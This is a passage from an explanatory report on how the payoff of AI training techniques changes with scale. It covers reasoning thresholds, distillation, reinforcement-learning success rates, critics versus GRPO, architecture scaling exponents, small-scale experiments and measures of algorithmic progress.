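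A threshold like this can arise without any sudden change in the model. Suppose a problem takes eight steps and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the chain 6% of the time (0.7^8), which may be no better than a guess. At 95% per step, it succeeds 66% of the time. Real models sometimes recover from mistakes, so this calculation is only approximate, but it fits the errors the researchers found. Among 50 wrong answers from a 137-billion-parameter model, 46% came from reasoning that was almost correct except for a calculation error or one missing step. Going from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters fixed many errors of this type.

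The content of the steps also mattered. When the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning, it did about as well as with ordinary prompting. It also did no better than with ordinary prompting when it gave the reasoning after the answer.

### How smaller models learned to reason

Both thresholds now seem specific to the models of 2021 and 2022. Developers routinely tune models with a few billion parameters to follow instructions, and many of these models reason step by step.

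Better pretraining was one cause. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text. On GSM8K and on the exam questions in MMLU, the models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The threshold was the same for models of different sizes, though the value 2.2 applies only to this text and this way of splitting it into tokens. On the multiple-choice exams, the pattern remained when Du and colleagues scored the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which is evidence against some researchers' earlier argument that such thresholds are an artifact of marking answers right or wrong.

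If loss is what matters, model size was important in 2022 mainly because developers usually lowered loss by building bigger models. Any better pretraining method also lets models reach the threshold with less compute. Du and colleagues give the example of LLaMA-13B, which beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute and less than a tenth of the parameters. They attribute this to longer training and better-filtered data.

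The other cause was distillation, in which a strong model writes out solutions and a smaller model learns to imitate them. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its smallest distilled model had 1.5 billion parameters and solved 28.9% of the problems on AIME 2024, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's far more expensive GPT-4o. Distillation explains only part of that score, because the starting model had already trained on a large amount of mathematical text.

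The training compute of a small distilled model is misleading because it leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, a large model that had to be able to reason before the small one could imitate it. Imitating good reasoning therefore requires much less scale than discovering it through reinforcement learning.

### Why reinforcement learning needs some success

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A common version scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the average for all attempts at that problem. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

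If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^64. The table assumes that all problems are equally hard for the model.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Average successes in 64 attempts | Problems with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6.4 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.64 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.064 | 6.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00064 | 0.064% |

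With 64 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, or 640,000 in total, a model that succeeds once in ten attempts would have at least one success to learn from on all but about a dozen problems. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would have one on only about six.

Under these conditions, a bigger model can take less compute to train than a smaller one, even though each of its attempts takes more. Suppose an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, at two operations per parameter per token. A model with a billion parameters uses 2 × 10^13 FLOP per attempt, and at a success rate of 1 in 100,000 it uses 2 × 10^18 FLOP per success. A model with 100 billion parameters uses a hundred times as much per attempt, but if it succeeds one time in ten, it uses 2 × 10^16 FLOP per success, a hundredth as much as the smaller model. These success rates are invented, so the ratio is not an estimate.

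The table also shows a steep change with no absolute cutoff. Developers can start a weak model on easier problems and move to harder ones as it improves, give partial credit, or first train it on worked solutions. These methods all raise the initial success rate, so the size at which reinforcement learning becomes worthwhile depends on the problems and the earlier training as well as on compute.

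### DeepSeek's two routes to a smaller reasoning model

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a strong pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), this raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%. At a success rate of 15.6%, a group of 64 attempts contains about ten successes on average, but there were some problems that the model never solved.

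The company then tried two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series. The model scored 47.0% on the same competition after more than 10,000 steps of direct reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was instead trained to imitate the finished R1 model's solutions, a method called distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that small models trained by reinforcement learning alone need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones.

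This is decent evidence that the starting model affects how far reinforcement learning can go, since a similar recipe took the larger model to 71.0% and the smaller one to 47.0%. It isn't a clean test of size, because the two models had learned from different text and the comparison covers only one small model. The 32-billion-parameter model also improved a great deal without a teacher, so it wasn't below any threshold. The distilled model benefited from the compute that went into R1, which a comparison of the two training runs alone leaves out.

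### Curves with a ceiling

Results like these are hard to turn into a compute-equivalent gain because scores on a set of problems level off. The most extensive public study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time and fitted S-shaped curves, in which performance rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens toward a ceiling. Many details that researchers argue about, such as how to normalize the rewards or order the problems, mostly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling and hardly moved the ceiling. For stable methods, performance early in a run predicted later performance well. That is encouraging for small experiments, but those predictions were for more reinforcement learning with the same recipe, not for a larger pretrained model.

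An invented example shows how ceilings affect the gain. Let the score be A/(1 + M/C), where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling and M is the compute needed to reach half the ceiling. The older method has A = 60 and M = 1, and the newer one has A = 70 and M = 2.

| Older method's compute | Its score | Compute the newer method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
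| 5 | 50.0 | 5 | 1 |
| 20 | 57.1 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 11.2 | 8.9 |

The newer method starts behind the older one and catches up at 5 units. At 12 units it scores 60, which the older method approaches but never reaches. The gain grows without bound as the newer method nears 12 units, and its size there reflects the older method's ceiling more than the newer method's efficiency.

### When a critic is worth its cost

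The best evidence of a reversal within reinforcement learning concerns the critic, a second network that estimates how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. Its estimates let training reward the particular steps that improved the model's chances, whereas a final pass or fail gives every step the same credit. PPO, long the standard algorithm, uses a critic. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, which instead compares each attempt with others at the same problem, and most developers of open models followed.

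*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs, using the same training objective and number of attempts per update for both. Only 96 of the runs involved language models. The rest trained small networks to control a simulated pendulum or running figure, which takes little enough compute to repeat many times.

In one set of language-model runs, a 4-billion-parameter model carried out tasks in a computer terminal. PPO scored up to 5.9 percentage points higher than GRPO at 128 or 512 attempts per update, but the two methods tied at 2,048. In mathematics, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best PPO version led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at 4 and 16 attempts per update, but GRPO matched or beat every PPO version at 1,024 or more.

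Comparing the methods by compute changed their ranking further. On the terminal tasks, PPO with small batches matched a GRPO run using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342, a compute gain of about 3.8x from having a critic. At the largest batch size, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute, so the critic's gain fell to between 0.7x and 0.8x. Keeping the critic therefore makes sense for a team with a small budget, but it might not in a large run.

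The explanation is a trade-off between noise and bias. Each update follows an estimate of the best direction in which to change the model. Estimates from a few attempts are noisy, and a critic reduces the noise, but its own mistakes push the estimate consistently to one side. More attempts average out the noise and leave the bias untouched. The researchers' approximation for how closely an update points in the right direction is

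agreement ≈ c/√(1 + ν/B)

where B is the number of attempts, ν measures the noise, and c is the best agreement possible with unlimited attempts. Take c = 0.80 and ν = 100 with a critic, and c = 0.95 and ν = 1,000 without one (invented values again). At 64 attempts, the agreement is 0.50 with the critic and 0.23 without. At 4,096 it is 0.79 with and 0.85 without, and the lines cross near 2,100.

The crossover also depends on the length of the task. For the pendulum, GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied most on its critic at a batch of 4 when an episode lasted 5 actions, but needed a batch of 65,536 when it lasted 200. In longer tasks, a single reward at the end reflects many more decisions, which makes the estimates noisier. Frontier developers have been increasing both their budgets and the length of the tasks. Larger budgets favor GRPO, while longer tasks favor critics, so critics may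 still be useful at the frontier.

The language-model evidence is fairly limited. The terminal experiments had one training run per setting, every run had a fixed number of updates, and Wei and colleagues didn't vary the size of the model. Group size is a further complication, because *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) found that smaller groups worked better than larger ones for GRPO in classical control tasks. Scale AI's experiments establish only a reversal with batch size and reinforcement learning compute in models of 3 billion to 4 billion parameters.

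### Capability gains that pretraining loss misses

Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it can't reflect anything that reinforcement learning adds. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point about a proposal to limit AI development by pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. His article compares loss with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article.

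| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text and in different units, so only models from the same company are comparable on loss.

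OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length. Their pretraining loss is almost the same as GPT-4o's, probably because they started from similar pretrained models, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by 6 points a year among models without such training. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 therefore equals about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate and almost four years at the slower one. A measure of algorithmic progress based on pretraining loss would miss almost all of this gain.

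GPT-4.5 shows the mismatch more plainly, since it has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. Lower loss still helped, since GPT-4.5 scores 10 points more than GPT-4o without being a reasoning model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability, not an upper one. Pretraining also still matters. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

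GPT-4o and o3 differ in how much compute they use to answer a question, as well as in their reinforcement learning during training. A reasoning model such as o3 writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and training compute doesn't include the extra compute this takes. According to *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), early reasoning models probably benefited from longer thinking only up to about the lengths they were trained on, while some recent ones keep improving well beyond those lengths. Because a reasoning model's score depends on how long the tester lets it think, a fair comparison with a non-reasoning model has to state the limit.

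Forethought points out that no one has published a clean curve of compute-equivalent gain against training compute for any of these methods. The MIT estimate of 3,360-fold progress doesn't include them, because it counts only improvements in pretraining loss. Measuring such a curve would require pretraining models of different sizes and training each with well-tuned reinforcement learning at several amounts of compute, and the result would still depend on data choices made earlier in training. Choosing a test is even harder, because reinforcement learning probably matters mainly for its benefits on tasks unlike those in training, and Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure those benefits.

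## Why the payoff changes with scale, and what small experiments can show

A training technique can gain or lose value with scale for several unrelated reasons, and forecasts should account for which one applies. If a network learns more from extra compute, its advantage may keep growing as runs get larger, whereas a technique that stops large runs from crashing has no benefit until runs are large enough to crash. The table compares the main cases.

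| Technique | Change as scale grows | Range measured | Likely reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | Gain grows about 1.9-fold with each tenfold increase in compute | 10^16 to about 2 × 10^17 FLOP | Steeper exponent, probably because the LSTM's state is small | Good for the direction, weak for the size |
| Stacking copies of the middle layers | Gain grows from 1.30 to 1.55 | 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, with a check near 10^21 | Steeper exponent, cause unknown | Fairly good, but from one study |
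| Vision Transformer instead of ResNet | Behind with 9 million images, ahead with 90 million | 9 million to 300 million images | Fewer built-in assumptions | Good for older ResNets, but newer convolutional networks kept up |
| Chinchilla rule instead of Kaplan rule | Gain grows | Up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP | The old rule failed outside its range | Strong for the direction, uncertain for the size |
| Mixture of experts instead of dense model | Gain grows about 26% with each tenfold increase in compute | 10^18 to 5 × 10^21 FLOP | Unclear, though longer training gives each expert more text | Fairly good |
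| Muon instead of AdamW | Roughly constant with good tuning, shrinking without it | Up to about 2 × 10^20 FLOP | Settings that no longer suited larger models | Good that poor tuning caused the decline, weak for any slow trend |
| Strict data filtering | Gain shrinks, then reverses | 4 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 FLOP, with small supplies of text | Large models can use poor text, and good text runs out | Good for small supplies, weak for the whole web |
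| Instruction tuning (2021) | Harmful up to 8 billion parameters, helpful from 68 billion | 422 million to 137 billion parameters | Minimum starting ability | Good for the models of 2021, but the threshold has since fallen |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Little effect on weak models, a large one on strong models | No clean series of sizes | Minimum success rate | Suggestive |
| Critic in reinforcement learning | Gain shrinks, then reverses as batches grow | Models with 3 billion to 4 billion parameters | The critic's own errors outlast the noise it removes | Limited |

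None of the compute ranges reaches that of GPT-4, so any figure for current models is an extrapolation.

### Reasons a gain grows or shrinks

The Transformer's higher scaling exponent describes its growing gain over the LSTM but doesn't explain it. The likely cause is the LSTM's fixed-size state, though nobody has isolated that effect. Nobody has identified a cause for the trend with copied middle layers. When the cause is unknown, the only reason to expect a trend to continue is that it has held so far.

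Built-in assumptions are easier to reason about. Suppose a network's error after n training examples is roughly

error = b + v/n

where v reflects how much the network has to learn from examples, and b is the permanent error that a false assumption causes. Count n in millions of pictures. A network with a helpful but slightly false assumption might have b = 0.02 and v = 1, and one without the assumption b = 0 and v = 3. With 10 million pictures, the errors are 0.12 with the assumption and 0.30 without it. The networks tie at 100 million pictures, and at a billion the errors are 0.021 and 0.003.

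If the assumption were exactly true, b would be 0, and the network with that assumption would need a third as many pictures at every scale. A crossover can therefore happen only if the assumption is false in some way. The assumption behind convolution may be so close to true that the error doesn't matter, which would explain why newer convolutional networks matched Vision Transformers even after training on 4 billion images. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found a similar pattern when measuring how closely a network's internal activity resembles that of a primate's visual system. Fully convolutional networks resembled it closely before any training, and large datasets gradually reduced the differences between designs.

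Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" is the best-known general statement of this idea. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes it as saying that researchers kept trying to design human knowledge into their systems, but most breakthroughs came from simple methods that could use more compute. The formula suggests, however, that built-in knowledge loses to these methods only where it is wrong. The critic in reinforcement learning fits the same pattern, because its mistakes have the same effect as a false assumption.

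Some techniques remove a limit that only large runs reach. As models and clusters of chips grow, gradients can explode or vanish, chips run out of memory, and the links between them become too slow. Patel and Han argue that much research on model design has pushed back such limits. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, they measured a 3.7-fold gain from six years of model improvements and a 12-fold gain from better data. But they regard 3.7 as a poor measure of what the model improvements achieved, because many of those improvements made larger runs possible. ZeRO, for example, divides the numbers that training has to keep in memory among many chips, which saves no memory when there is only one chip. A compute-equivalent gain describes such techniques badly, because it is about 1 until the old method hits the limit and undefined once the old method can't finish the run.

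Some techniques also have a scale threshold because they work only once a model has a certain level of ability. Better pretraining or a good teacher can give a much smaller model that ability, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. A memory limit, by contrast, changes only when someone changes the hardware or the code.

The gain from replacing the Kaplan rule grew with scale because the old rule's error grew. Any rule fit to small runs can fail this way when researchers apply it to large ones, and the failure can affect the newer method as well as the older one. For example, Muon's apparent decline probably came from its weight-decay setting.

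### Whether a better network changes the exponent

Several large studies found that a better architecture lowers the whole loss curve without making it steeper. If that were always true, a new architecture would give the same gain at every scale, and the LSTM result would have to be a mistake.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained networks for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition on growing amounts of data. For word prediction, they compared LSTMs of two and four layers with another kind of recurrent network, using between 0.1% and 40% of a standard collection of text. Each network's loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with almost exactly the same exponent, 0.066. Two quite different speech networks also shared an exponent. In a model that predicted text letter by letter,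 changing the optimizer lowered the loss by about 5% and left the exponent nearly the same (0.094 and 0.095). The researchers concluded that it should be possible to choose between designs on small datasets, because the better one should keep its relative lead as the data grows.

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing the LSTM against the Transformer in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, a study of machine translation. One of their networks was an ordinary Transformer. Another kept the Transformer for reading the source sentence but used an LSTM to write the translation. They trained the networks on up to 512 million pairs of sentences and fitted the loss with

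L = α·(1/D + c)^p

where D is the number of pairs in millions and c reflects the limited size of the network. A shared exponent p of 0.285 fitted both networks well, with α at 1.97 for the Transformer and 2.01 for the hybrid. While data is the main limit, the hybrid therefore needs (2.01/1.97)^(1/0.285), or about 8% more sentence pairs, at any level of loss. One change to the data did lower the exponent. When a program had produced the source sentences by translating backwards from the target language, the exponent fell from 0.27 to about 0.20.

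Theories of scaling give a reason for this. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, picture a network as dividing the range of possible inputs into small cells and fitting a simple function inside each. If the data varies in d independent ways, halving the width of every cell takes 2^d times as many cells, and so about 2^d times as many parameters. It also cuts the loss to about a sixteenth. Together these give

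L ∝ N^(−4/d)

so data with 40 dimensions would give an exponent of 0.1. The design of the network doesn't appear in the formula. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) applies the same argument to the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) reaches a power law by a different route. In its deliberately simple model, the exponent depends on how quickly the frequency of examples falls from common to rare ones, though its author doesn't know whether the exact relation holds outside the model.

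More recently, Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore argued in *Neural Scaling Universality* that current language models all share the same scaling exponents, and that these come from general features such as the way a network turns scores into probabilities. They argued that architecture and data change only the constants.

The experiments with LSTMs contradict the strict version of this view. Gundlach and colleagues found a higher exponent for the Transformer than for the LSTM on text, and Droppo and Elibol found the same on speech. The text result is open to question because its LSTMs had only one layer, but Droppo and Elibol added layers as their LSTMs grew, in a proportion that preliminary tests had favored, and still found a gap. However, their paper describes a single learning-rate schedule for models of all sizes, which weakens the speech result.

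Tay and colleagues also fitted a separate slope for each of their designs. The ordinary Transformer had the steepest, at 0.54, and a close variant had 0.49. The Performer, which approximates attention to save computation, had 0.25, and ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer, had 0.08. These slopes are only a rough guide, partly because they depend on how the researchers chose to enlarge each model. The mixture of experts had a slope of 0.23, even though it beat the ordinary Transformer at the four smaller sizes. Its largest version did worse than its second largest, and the researchers warn that they had scaled it badly.

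The studies conflict mostly because they compared different things. Hestness's language models were all recurrent, and Bansal's hybrid was half Transformer. Bansal and colleagues say they don't know whether their result would hold for very different architectures. Gundlach and colleagues agree with the earlier studies about smaller changes, since neither the choice of optimizer nor the components later added to the Transformer changed the slope much. The disagreement is therefore about a few large design changes.

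The studies also measured different exponents, because Hestness and Bansal varied the amount of data, D, while the LSTM studies varied compute. If the best model size grows as D^s, compute grows as D^(1+s), and a data exponent p becomes a compute exponent of p/(1+s). In the Baidu experiments, s was 0.69 for the two-layer LSTM and 0.78 for the four-layer one. With the same data exponent, their compute exponents would be 0.0388 and 0.0369. The two-layer network's compute-equivalent gain over the four-layer one would grow by about 12% with each tenfold increase in compute, assuming both make the same number of passes through the data. That is much less than the 1.9-fold growth in the MIT study, but it shows how a gain can be constant when measured in data and still grow when measured in compute.

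The LSTM's slope could also look shallower over a short range if it had the same exponent as the Transformer but leveled off at a higher loss. To explain the whole gap in the text experiments, though, the LSTM's floor would have to be about 2.7 instead of 1.9, which seems too high. Gundlach and colleagues' fits put the floor close to 1.9 for both networks, although a fit over such a short range can't locate it precisely. Droppo and Elibol also found a common floor for speech.

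*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) offers the best way to reconcile the results. It borrows the idea of a universality class from physics, where different materials can share the same exponents. Many architectures might belong to one class, in which the data sets the exponent and the design changes only the constants. Networks with a single hidden layer appear to fall outside it and scale much worse. There might also be an undiscovered class with better exponents than today's. The paper doesn't discuss the LSTM, but the idea fits recurrent networks fairly well. The old LSTM would fall outside the Transformer's class, whereas the xLSTM, which has a much larger state, falls close to the Transformer's line when models are plotted by size. To test this, researchers would need to train old and new recurrent networks over at least four orders of magnitude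 of compute, with careful tuning at every size.

### Finding scale-dependent techniques in small runs

A gain that grows with scale can still be easy to find in small experiments. The Transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at the smallest scale in the MIT experiments, so a test that small would have picked the right network but greatly underestimated its advantage at large scale. A technique that helps at large scale but looks useless or harmful in small runs is harder to find.

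In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted past techniques by this distinction. They call a technique compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but helps little or does harm at low compute. They put the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models, sparse attention and multi-query attention in the compute-dependent group. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention stores less information about each token by sharing keys and values among parts of the attention layer. From earlier papers, the researchers estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixtures of experts, but under 2 for the compute-independent techniques.

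They then tested several techniques in small language models, training each for 50,000 steps.

| Technique | Their classification | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization (rescales the numbers inside a network) | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
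| Rotary embeddings (encode the positions of tokens) | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to run the same arithmetic) | Compute-independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three compute-independent techniques together | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues read these results as support for their classification, because the compute-dependent techniques harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one. But the combined gain from the compute-independent techniques also fell by nearly half, while the model only about doubled in size. If that trend continued, the gain would disappear at roughly 220 million parameters, yet developers still use these techniques, or close relatives, in models thousands of times larger. The drop probably reflects short training and poorly matched settings, which may also explain the compute-dependent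 techniques' improvement.

Some of the published figures also conflict. The larger model with sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the ordinary model. By the paper's definition, any model that reaches the ordinary model's final loss within the same number of steps has a gain of at least 1, but its table gives 0.964. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from clearly worse to clearly better, but if the gain is right, it was still slightly worse at the larger size.

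Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, drew a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an essay for Epoch AI. He wrote that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and could not simply have been scaled up from smaller versions. Critics replied that the Transformer, mixtures of experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in experiments of around 10^19 FLOP. One modern chip can do that much computation in a few hours. The Chicago group's figures support the critics on the Transformer. Its basic version took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train and translated at least as well as an older system that had taken 7.7 × 10^19, so a gain of more than 20-fold was visible from the start. The paper is also more cautious than the essay, and says that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent techniques in small experiments.

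The critics also argued that the tests are inconclusive. Developers use multi-query attention mainly to make a finished model cheaper to run, which training loss doesn't measure. In its inventor's tests, multi-query attention cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds and left training speed about the same. Developers can predict most of the memory saving at any size with simple arithmetic, since a network that shares one set of keys and values among 16 parts of a layer stores a sixteenth as many as one that gives each part its own set. More generally, the critics said a gain that changes with scale is a problem for small experiments only if it changes unpredictably.

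Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, provides broader evidence in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He identified 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large open models, and added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about eleven hours at full speed on one H100. About half of the innovations took less compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. Nine took almost no compute, because they run the same arithmetic more efficiently and don't need a full training run to show the gain. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware, such as ZeRO, whose developers used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

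These figures count only the compute used to first demonstrate each innovation. They leave out failed attempts and most of the later experiments that checked whether an innovation still worked in larger models. They may also overstate the compute needed, since researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to conserve it. Among innovations that took a meaningful amount of compute to demonstrate, that amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that compute for notable training runs grew about 4.1-fold a year. If both figures are right, the ratio of compute in a notable training run to compute in a first demonstration has grown by about 60% a year, so researchers have had to extrapolate further each year.

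Josephson fairly points out that an experiment can be small by frontier standards and still use a lot of compute. A leading developer can run an experiment on a hundred H100s, which at full speed would perform 6 × 10^22 FLOP in a week. That is a tiny fraction of the compute in a frontier training run, but about 1,500 times the total for the Transformer paper. Experiments of this size could reveal techniques that do worse than the alternatives at 10^19 FLOP but better at 10^22.

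We can't tell from the historical record how many techniques of that kind exist. Sanderson and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describing how researchers usually keep ideas that work at small scale, test those at medium scale, and then try the survivors in larger experiments. A technique that loses at small scale gets no further, so it never appears on a list like Barnett's. The critics conceded that large single advances are probably easier to spot than most. There is good evidence that researchers have found very large gains with little compute, but it can't show that they found most of the gains available.

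Larger runs do make a growing gain easier to notice. Poor tuning of AdamW alone has thrown off measured gains by up to a factor of two. The gain from stacking copied layers, at its measured rate of growth, would not reach that size until about 10^23 FLOP, so someone who carelessly compared the technique with an ordinary Transformer at a smaller scale could easily miss the gain. By contrast, Forethought points out that even a very badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM in a modern training run.

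### Comparing slopes across several sizes

The standard remedy is to test a candidate at several scales and extrapolate the trend:

1. Choose at least four compute budgets, with the largest at least a hundred times the smallest.
2. At each budget, train several model sizes with the old method and the new one, tuning both, and keep the lowest loss for each.
3. Fit a scaling law to each method and compare the exponents as well as the losses.
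4. Train one larger model and check the prediction.

*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) followed most of this procedure for an unusual kind of network, whose units communicate in brief pulses. After fitting results from four compute budgets, the researchers predicted a loss of 2.74 for a run with ten times the compute of the largest, and measured 2.76. The prediction was good, but if the loss were 1.0 above its floor and the exponent were 0.1, an error of 0.02 would be equivalent to about 22% of the compute, which is more than many useful techniques save.

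A comparison is fair only if each method uses its own best settings. Chen and colleagues therefore found the best ratio of tokens to parameters for each design, and it ranged from 5.3 to 6.4. They found no clear drift in this ratio across five budgets, although five points could easily be too few to detect a modest one.

Even small errors in an exponent matter when researchers extrapolate over a large range of compute. Suppose the older method's exponent is 0.080, the newer method's is 0.084, and the two methods tie at 10^21 FLOP. Researchers have to estimate the newer method's exponent. The table gives the gain they would predict for an older-method run a thousand times larger.

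| Estimated exponent of the newer method | Predicted gain at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 0.076 | 0.7 |
| 0.080 | 1.0 |
| 0.084 (true value) | 1.4 |
| 0.088 | 1.9 |
| 0.092 | 2.5 |

An error of 0.008 in either direction moves the prediction from a serious loss to a large gain. If the smallest run used 10^20 FLOP, a 1.9% error in its measured loss above the floor would be enough to cause this, and poor tuning can easily produce an error of that size.

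Testing over a wider range of compute makes the prediction much more precise. If the smallest run used 10^18 FLOP, the same 1.9% error would change the exponent by only 0.0027, and the predicted gain would be between 1.1 and 1.7. With equal numbers of runs at 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, the three smaller budgets add only 11% to the compute used at the largest. But very small runs introduce errors of their own, as with the Kaplan rule, and at some point they stop being informative. Hestness and colleagues found that image networks trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per category did no better than guessing, so runs at that scale can't show which design is better.

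This method misses thresholds because there is no trend to extrapolate. If a technique does nothing below 10^22 FLOP, runs at 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 will all give a gain of 1, meaning no improvement. A curve will fit these results very well and also predict a gain of 1 at 10^24. Small runs would have been even more misleading for instruction tuning in 2021, which did harm at each of the three smallest sizes.

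Researchers can sometimes get around this by measuring something that changes before the threshold. For example, a model that never finishes an eight-step problem may still be getting better at single steps. They can also recreate a large run's conditions in a small one, as Mohri and colleagues did when they reduced the supply of text until small models used all of it. Both approaches require researchers to know in advance what will matter at large scale. If they don't know, they can find the threshold only by doing a larger run.

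## How much past progress depended on growing compute

Forecasts of AI progress usually start from a historical rate. The most common estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If the gain from a technique grows with scale, bigger training runs raise this measured rate even without new techniques. The most detailed reconstruction so far attributes most of the past rate to two changes whose gains grow with scale. But it leaves out better training data, which has improved even small models a great deal.

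### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy with less compute

The simplest way to measure progress is to compare how much compute old and new methods need to reach the same result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this with AlexNet, the 2012 image network that set off widespread interest in deep learning. They trained later networks from open-source code and stopped each one when the right label was among its top five guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet test images, which was AlexNet's score. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved every 16 months.

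EfficientNet made 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and used half as much computation per pass. GoogleNet, an earlier design than EfficientNet, used more computation per pass than AlexNet but needed so many fewer passes that it was still 4.3 times as efficient.

The measured 44-fold gain in efficiency depends on some small choices. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for lowering the learning rate, and this change alone often raised a newer network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

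The choice of target matters even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied the same definition to several accuracy levels, counting only the top guess. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. Few networks had reached 88% at the time, so the faster rate presumably reflects a brief period just after the first one did so with more compute than necessary.

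An estimate based on how much compute networks need to reach a fixed target can't be inflated by bigger budgets, because newer networks need less and less compute to reach it. For the same reason, it measures gains only in small runs. Hernandez and Brown nevertheless combined their estimate with the growth of the largest training runs, which used 300,000 times as much compute in 2018 as in 2012, and concluded that effective compute had risen 7.5 million-fold. This implies a 25-fold algorithmic gain, which is what they had measured for a 2018 network at AlexNet's accuracy. The 7.5 million figure is correct only if a gain measured in runs no larger than AlexNet's also holds in runs hundreds of thousands of times larger.

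### A regression over published language models

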